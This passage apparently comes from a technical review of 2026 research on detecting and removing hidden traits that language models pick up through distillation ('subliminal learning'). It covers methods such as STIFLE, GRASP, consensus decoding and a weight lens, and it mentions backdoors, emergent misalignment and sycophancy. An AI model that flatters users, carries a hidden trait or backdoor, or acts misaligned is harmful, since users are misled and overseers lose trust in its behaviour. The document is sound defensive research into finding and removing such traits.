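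Two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions typically have an absolute similarity of about 0.014, so 0.04 is little more than chance. After the signals passed through later layers, the effects of the two directions had a similarity of 0.42. The 0.04 similarity is between an adapter's direction and a direction in the internal signals, so it doesn't contradict the high similarity between whole weight updates. Together, the two measurements show that two changes can look unrelated at one layer and have similar effects later. A consensus mask over models that reached the same behavior in different ways would miss much of what produced it.

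### Subtracting an opposite fine-tune

Contrastive weight arithmetic is a way to cancel shared changes instead of keeping them. A developer fine-tunes one copy of a model on examples of a behavior and another on examples of its opposite, then subtracts:

w = θ₊ − θ₋ = τ₊ − τ₋

Subtracting the weights of a copy trained to be blunt from those of a copy trained to flatter cancels the base weights and any change that both copies made for the same reason. Suppose that any further training lowers a weight by 0.3, while learning to flatter the user raises it by 0.1 and learning to be blunt lowers it by 0.1. Training on flattery then lowers the weight by about 0.2 in every model, so a consensus mask keeps a change of −0.2. Negating this change to unlearn flattery would raise the weight by 0.2, which is the direction that makes the model more flattering. The contrast between the two copies is −0.2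 − (−0.4) = +0.2, which correctly shows that learning to flatter raises the weight.

Researchers have used such contrasts to make language models more or less sycophantic, and this often generalized further beyond the training examples than adding a direction to the model's activations did. For monitoring, they built a contrast for "evil" behavior and compared it with the updates of other fine-tuned models. Apart from a few outliers, its cosine similarity with an update predicted whether the update came from data that cause emergent misalignment. This required no examples of the models behaving badly.

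The method cancels whatever the two data sets share, so the result depends on which data set is chosen as the opposite. Cars, for example, have no natural opposite. Contrasting them with trucks would cancel what the model learned about wheels and headlights, while contrasting them with textures would keep it. The cancellation is also approximate because it assumes that shared and specific changes simply add up, which is plausible for small updates but less so after long training.

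### The missing control

Checking whether the forget set caused the signs to agree requires a control group. A developer could train a second set of models from the same base, with the same settings, on data unrelated to the forget set. Where the models in both groups agree on the same sign for a weight, something other than the forget set is probably the cause. The remaining weights with agreeing signs are the most likely to reflect what the forget set taught.

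Kim and colleagues have already trained suitable models. Their CLIP pools for the eight data sets used the same 30 combinations of image alterations, although the number of passes through the data ranged from 30 to 100. If the 240 models still exist, the comparison needs no further training.

The Cars mask keeps 18% of the changed weights, and the textures mask keeps about 14%. If the two masks were unrelated, about 14% of the weights that pass the Cars mask would also pass the textures mask, and half of those would have matching signs. A larger overlap alone would prove little, because some weights may move more than others under any training. The signs are more informative. If they match at about 50% of the weights in both masks, each data set has determined the signs of its own changes. If they match at nearly 100%, the changes that the two masks keep probably share a cause.

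The choice of control data determines which shared causes the comparison can detect.

| Control data | Shared causes that it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Web images with captions, as in pre-training | Weight decay and general drift |
| Textures or traffic signs | The above, plus the task type and output format |
| Trucks and buses | The above, plus features common to vehicles |
| The same car photographs with shuffled labels | The above, plus the pictures themselves, leaving only the link to the right names |

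The control data should also come from a different source. If one teacher model generated both data sets, for example, both groups could pick up its hidden traits, which would then look like general drift in the comparison.

The developer would then subtract only the weights that survive the comparison and measure forgetting at the same ImageNet accuracy as before. If the filtered mask produces more forgetting, the original mask contained shared changes that were lowering ImageNet accuracy. If it produces much less, the shared changes were causing much of the forgetting.

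Comparing signs would still leave some cases unresolved because it ignores the sizes of the changes. Suppose that training on textures raises a weight by 0.1 and training on cars raises it by 0.8. The signs match, so the control would exclude the weight, even though most of the change comes from cars.

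## Measuring how evenly a change appears across data sets

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces STIFLE, a method that takes those sizes into account. The method fine-tunes one base model on several data sets and looks for the change whose strength varies least between them. It is meant to find traits that a model has picked up from its training data without its developers noticing.

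### Traits that the data never mention

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that doesn't mention it, which they call subliminal learning. They told a teacher to love owls and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. When they asked the student for its favorite animal, it named the owl more often than before. Harmful dispositions can spread the same way, and filtering the data doesn't stop them.

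The effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base model. Cloud and colleagues proved that, in this case, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about.

This suggests a way to find a trait without knowing what it is. Suppose one teacher model generates number sequences, computer code and news summaries, and a separate student is trained on each. The students learn different skills, but they all also move toward the teacher. The trait should then be about equally strong in every student's weight update, while the strength of each skill varies between them.

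### The inconsistency measure and the estimator

Let Δ_1 to Δ_m be the weight updates from m data sets. A direction v is a pattern of change across all the weights, written as one number per weight and scaled to length 1. Its strength in update j is the inner product c_j(v) = Δ_j · v, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The inconsistency of the direction is

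ρ(v) = Var(v) / c̄(v)²

where c̄(v) is the mean of the m strengths and Var(v) is their variance. Doubling every strength multiplies the top and the bottom by four, so ρ measures evenness and ignores size.

There are far too many directions to test one by one, so STIFLE computes its answer from two summaries of the updates. One is the mean update Δ̄. The other is the scatter matrix

S = (1/m) Σ_j (Δ_j − Δ̄)(Δ_j − Δ̄)ᵀ

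which records how much the updates differ along each direction. The estimated trait direction is

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the parts of the mean update that vary a lot between data sets. S has a row and a column for every weight, but it is built from only m updates, so the program never has to invert a matrix larger than m × m.

The table gives invented strengths for a trait and a useful skill in four data sets.

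| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Mean | Variance | ρ | Mean ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 400 |
| Skill | 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.156 | 1.6 |

All eight strengths are positive, so a sign rule applied to these two directions keeps both. The mean weights the skill 4 times as heavily as the trait. In this example the two strengths are uncorrelated, so S⁻¹ divides each mean by its variance, and the estimator weights the trait 250 times as heavily as the skill.

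Egan and colleagues prove that û points close to the trait under three assumptions. The trait must have a positive strength in every update and an inconsistency of at most ρ_trait, while every skill that the data sets share has an inconsistency of at least ρ_skill, a much larger number. The trait's strength must be nearly uncorrelated with the strength of any skill, so that a data set that trains coding more heavily doesn't also transmit more of the trait. And the data sets must differ enough for whatever is peculiar to each to cancel in the average. Then

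share of û pointing away from the trait ≤ (ρ_trait / ρ_skill)² + O(ε)

The share is a fraction of û's squared length, and ε is the small departure that the last two assumptions allow. In the example, the bound is (0.0025 / 0.156)², or about 0.00026. The true share is lower, at 0.000016, because the skill is four times as strong as the trait and the estimator suppresses stronger skills more at a given inconsistency. The theorem applies only when the skills are at least as strong as the trait. Egan and colleagues note that when the trait clearly dominates, the plain average already points toward it.

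Requiring a positive strength in every update is a sign-consensus condition on a direction instead of a single weight. STIFLE also requires the strength to be even across updates.

### Single weights and directions

In the example, we assumed we already knew which directions were the trait and the skill. A program that compares signs uses only the weights, and the trait and the skill can both affect the same weight. Suppose the trait raises two weights, G and H, by the same amount, while the skill raises G and lowers H. With the strengths above, the two weights change as follows.

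| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Mean | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G (trait + skill) | +3.05 | +7.05 | +3.95 | +5.95 | +5 | 0.10 |
| H (trait − skill) | −0.95 | −4.95 | −2.05 | −4.05 | −3 | 0.28 |
| G + H | +2.10 | +2.10 | +1.90 | +1.90 | +2 | 0.0025 |

The signs match across data sets at both weights, so a consensus mask keeps the averages, +5 at G and −3 at H. Subtracting them would remove the trait along with four times as much of the skill. H falls in every data set even though the trait raises it. Checking each weight for evenness wouldn't help either, because both vary about as much as the skill does. Only the sum of the changes at G and H is nearly constant. STIFLE detects this because S also includes how G and H vary together. Before scaling, the estimator gives 200.8 at G and 199.2 at H, which almost exactly matches the trait's equal effect on both weights.

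Subliminal traits seem to take this form. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that instructing the teacher to love an animal acts much like adding one fixed vector to its internal signals, and that the student learns a similar vector. Adding the student's vector to the original model produced the trait without fine-tuning. Undoing the student's change along that vector removed more than half of the trait.

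*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) reports a similar concentration in the weights. Any update to a weight matrix can be split into rank-1 pieces, each of which links one pattern in the layer's input to one pattern in its output. Keeping only the largest piece of each update preserved most of the trait when the adapter's rank was below 64. A rank-1 piece can change every weight in its matrix, most of them by very little. A sign vote is applied to each weight separately, after the changes from the skills have been added to these small changes.

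### Removing an animal preference

Egan and colleagues tested STIFLE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-weight language model. They told the teacher to love one of nine animals and had it produce data for ten tasks. Six tasks were continuing lists of numbers, names, colors, chemical elements, instruments or minerals. The other four were writing code, solving math problems, answering commonsense questions and summarizing news. Filters removed anything that hinted at the animal. When the animal was the lion, a judge model rejected the names Lionel, Leo and Samson.

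They then trained a separate rank-8 LoRA adapter on each data set, with up to 10,000 examples. The preference passed to students in every task, but not always strongly. Lists of names transmitted it well for all nine animals, while news summaries transmitted it at close to 100% for the whale and not at all for the giraffe. This doesn't fit easily with the assumption that the trait is equally strong in every update, though the weights might change evenly even where behavior doesn't. Measured values of ρ would settle the question, but Egan and colleagues report none.

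For each task, they estimated û from the other nine adapters and edited the tenth:

θ(α) = θ_base + Δ − α(Δ · û)û

Here Δ is the held-out update and α is the removal strength. At α = 0 the edit changes nothing, and at α = 1 it removes the update's entire component along û. They measured the preference with 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

| Removal strength | Effect on the model |
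|---|---|
| 0 to about 1 | The preference faded, and performance on the task held up |
| About 1 to 5 | The preference came back, and task performance dropped sharply |
| About 5 to 8 | The model named the animal even when asked about other things, such as the capital of France |
| Above about 8 | The answers became incoherent |

In every task with a performance score, some α between 0 and 1 removed the preference without harming performance. The code task had no score. For the list tasks, the score was the share of answers in the right format, and formatting is an easy skill to preserve.

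Egan and colleagues suggest using a large α to discover the trait. A developer who sees owls appear in unrelated answers can then write a test for owls and look for the smallest α at which the model passes. The developer therefore needs to know the trait to choose α, though not to find û.

The preference returns above α = 1, which is odd because the edit should have reversed the trait by then. The way the program stores the adapters may explain this. Egan and colleagues write that each flattened adapter has about 20 million numbers, which matches the two thin LoRA factors, whereas their products would have about 6.5 billion. If the edit scales the trait's part of both factors by 1 − α, the trait's part of their product scales by (1 − α)². That part is zero at α = 1, back at full strength at α = 2, and 81 times its original strength at α = 10, which fits the pattern in the table.

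Comparing factors also has the same problem as sign-based merging of adapters, because different pairs of factors can produce the same update. The comparison is safest if all ten adapters started from the same random factors, but Egan and colleagues don't say whether they did.

### What the experiments leave open

Neither the main experiments nor the appendices compare STIFLE with a plain average of the nine adapters or with a sign-consensus mask. The average is the more important baseline because û is a weighted combination of the nine updates. If all nine had the same length and every pair overlapped equally, the weights would be equal and û would be the plain average. How much S⁻¹ contributes depends on how far the real updates are from that case. Shrinking the held-out update by a constant factor would be another useful baseline, since a weaker update might lose the preference before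 it loses the format.

Also, as long as none of the nine updates, each with 20 million entries, is a linear combination of the others, some direction always exists along which all nine are exactly equally strong, so finding an even direction proves nothing by itself. Testing û on a tenth adapter guards against this, and the preference did fade there.

Egan and colleagues present the method as a screening tool because it always returns a direction, even when the teacher has no trait. The direction could also come from other causes that all the students share, such as general drift in fine-tuning. As a control for trait transfer, they trained students of a teacher with no animal preference, but they don't report running STIFLE on those students. That test would show what û looks like when the teacher has no preference to pass on.

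They also note that all the experiments used one model and rank-8 adapters, and that they cannot explain why some animals transfer better than others. The same instruction created the trait in every task, and they haven't tested a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a trigger appears and could be strong in some data sets and absent from others. They argue that a trait that transfers unevenly is less worrying because students won't acquire it reliably. That is reasonable for a general preference, but less so for a backdoor, which is dangerous even if it rarely shows.

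### Finding a hidden factor in a single fine-tune

STIFLE needs several data sets from one teacher. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by an overlapping team, works with a single data set. It considers data that teach a task together with something unintended. For instance, every example of insecure code in a data set may also convey the attitude of someone hiding malicious intent.

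GRASP fine-tunes the model once and records the largest rank-1 piece of each update. It then discards that model and fine-tunes again from the base, removing the part of every gradient that lies along the recorded piece. The model can still use whatever the base already had along that piece, but training can't add to it.

GRASP assumes that the hidden factor pushes every example's gradient in the same direction and more strongly than the task does. It also assumes that the task has many parts, so its push spreads over many directions. If the task's average push is a tenth as strong as the factor's and spreads evenly over 25 directions, the theorem guarantees an alignment of at least 1 − 2 × 0.1 / √25 = 0.96, minus a noise term that shrinks as the data set grows. GRASP therefore identifies the unwanted factor by its large size, whereas STIFLE was designed for traits that are smaller than the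 skills around them. A developer who doesn't know which case applies may need to try both.

| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted behavior, ordinary fine-tuning | Unwanted behavior, GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% misaligned answers | 0.0% | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% misaligned answers | 0.5% | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Right-leaning financial posts | 0.473 chance of a right-leaning answer | 0.397 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

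The task scores use different scales, and for the first two data sets they measure how well the model learned to write insecure code or give bad advice. In the political test, the untrained model gave a right-leaning answer with probability 0.336, so GRASP removed a little over half of the drift. The score for financial advice rose compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but both fine-tuned models gave worse advice than the untrained model, which scored 1.69.

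### Comparing answers instead of weights

Agreement across data sets can also identify what to keep. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) assume that a developer has several data sets for one task, each from a different supplier. The useful skill should appear in all of them, while unwanted side effects should differ. This is the reverse of STIFLE's setting, in which one teacher writes every data set and the shared part is unwanted.

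One method fine-tunes one model per supplier and, at each step of writing, combines the models' probabilities for every possible next token. If all the models raise a token's probability above the base model's, the method applies the smallest rise. If they all lower it, the method applies the smallest drop, and if they disagree, it keeps the base model's probability. It then rescales the results to add up to 1. The rule resembles a sign-consensus mask on probabilities, with the smallest change in place of the average.

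| Token | Base | Model 1 | Model 2 | Combined | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| b | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| c | 0.60 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

Both models favor token a more than the base does, so a's value rises. They disagree about b and c, which keep the base's values until the rescaling. Running every model for each token takes a lot of compute, so Narang and colleagues use the combined predictions to write new training answers and fine-tune a fresh copy of the base on them.

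In their subliminal-learning test, one data set carried a hidden preference for pandas and another for eagles, while both taught the model to end its answers with a joke. The new model ended 86% of its answers with a joke, and its two animal preferences together exceeded the base model's by only 0.55 percentage points. Averaging the adapters also kept the useful behavior but preserved more of the side effects from a single data set.

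Because the rule compares the models' predictions, it works whether or not the same weights or directions changed in each model. But it does rely on the suppliers being independent. If one teacher had written both data sets, the models' predictions would agree on its trait and the rule would keep it.

Narang and colleagues also tested partial agreement, which nobody seems to have tried with NegMerge. They trained four models, three of which learned to add the joke. Requiring all four to agree removed it from all 128 answers, while requiring only three kept it in 104 of them. But when three of the four models had trained on bad medical advice, requiring three to agree still left 36 bad answers out of 80. The threshold has to be higher than the number of sources that share a fault, and a developer usually has to guess that number.

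### Reading a trait's name from the weights

STIFLE shows a developer what a trait is by amplifying it. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, read its name from the weights of a single student. For each candidate word, they take the base model's internal signal for that word and subtract the average signal for all the candidates. Their weight lens then measures how much of the student's update writes along that direction:

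s(w) = Σ_m ‖t_wᵀ ΔW_m‖²

Here t_w is the direction for word w, scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over the matrices ΔW_m that write to the model's internal signal in nine of its later layers. The guess is the word with the highest score.

They tested 30 students whose teachers loved one of three animals or three colors. Among 12,688 English words, the lens ranked the right word first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. For the cat students, it ranked "kitten" first. The lens needed no training data and no other model for comparison.

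Telling whether a student has a trait at all does require comparing it with other students, because the lens ranks some word first for any model. Amjith and colleagues therefore trained neutral students on numbers from a teacher without instructions, and measured how far each word's score stood out from its scores in those students. This separated students with a trait from neutral ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.998. When they read the average change in a student's internal signals instead of its weights, they needed other students for comparison even to name the trait. Without them, generic words such as "awesome" came first and the trait never reached the top ten, but with them it did for 26 of the 30 students.

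The lens can find only what its candidate words describe. For 19 students of teachers that hated an animal or a color, it never ranked the trait in the top ten and instead favored words such as "coward" and "stressful". When the candidates included phrases such as "hate owl", the right phrase came first for 11 of the 19. A political slant or a tendency to flatter would probably be harder to catch with a list of single words.

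### Does subliminal learning depend on the adapter?

STIFLE's experiments all used rank-8 adapters, and researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning depends on that choice. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at middle ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights, so they call it an artifact of LoRA. It peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. At rank 32, a student trained with Qwen's default instructions mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the same instructions but in 12.9% with none, close to the untrained model's 8.9%.

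Blank and colleagues also saw the effect only in low-rank training, and only with optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight. In their account, without this adjustment, a few weights with very large gradients drown out the faint signal along the teacher's vector.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, because low ranks need higher learning rates. The peak at middle ranks disappeared, and the effect fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained.

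They conclude that LoRA matters because it restricts the update, and that other restrictions also work. With 10,000 examples, a rank-256 adapter barely picked up the preference. Adding a penalty on large weights made the preference at least about as strong as in a rank-8 adapter, and more data had a similar effect. Training all the weights also transmitted the trait, but took orders of magnitude more examples than a rank-2 adapter. With enough data, even plain gradient descent worked. Amjith and colleagues trained all the weights of two students on 100,000 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, then used the students to interpret prompts for an image generator. Consistent with the earlier results, the generator drew cats 21 percentage points more often than with the original model.

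The evidence favors Feng and colleagues on the adapter question, because they tuned each setting and found the same tendency with two other ways of passing on hidden preferences. Low-rank training makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary for it. Egan and colleagues therefore tested STIFLE where traits transfer easily. A company that distills a model by training all its weights on millions of examples could still pass on a trait, and no one seems to have tested whether the trait would appear as evenly across data sets in that case.

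Feng and colleagues also found that direct questions can miss a trait. Many of their students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favorite animal in one word, but mentioned the animal when asked for a short story. Egan and colleagues judged removal mainly by direct questions, so some of the preference may remain in ordinary conversation.
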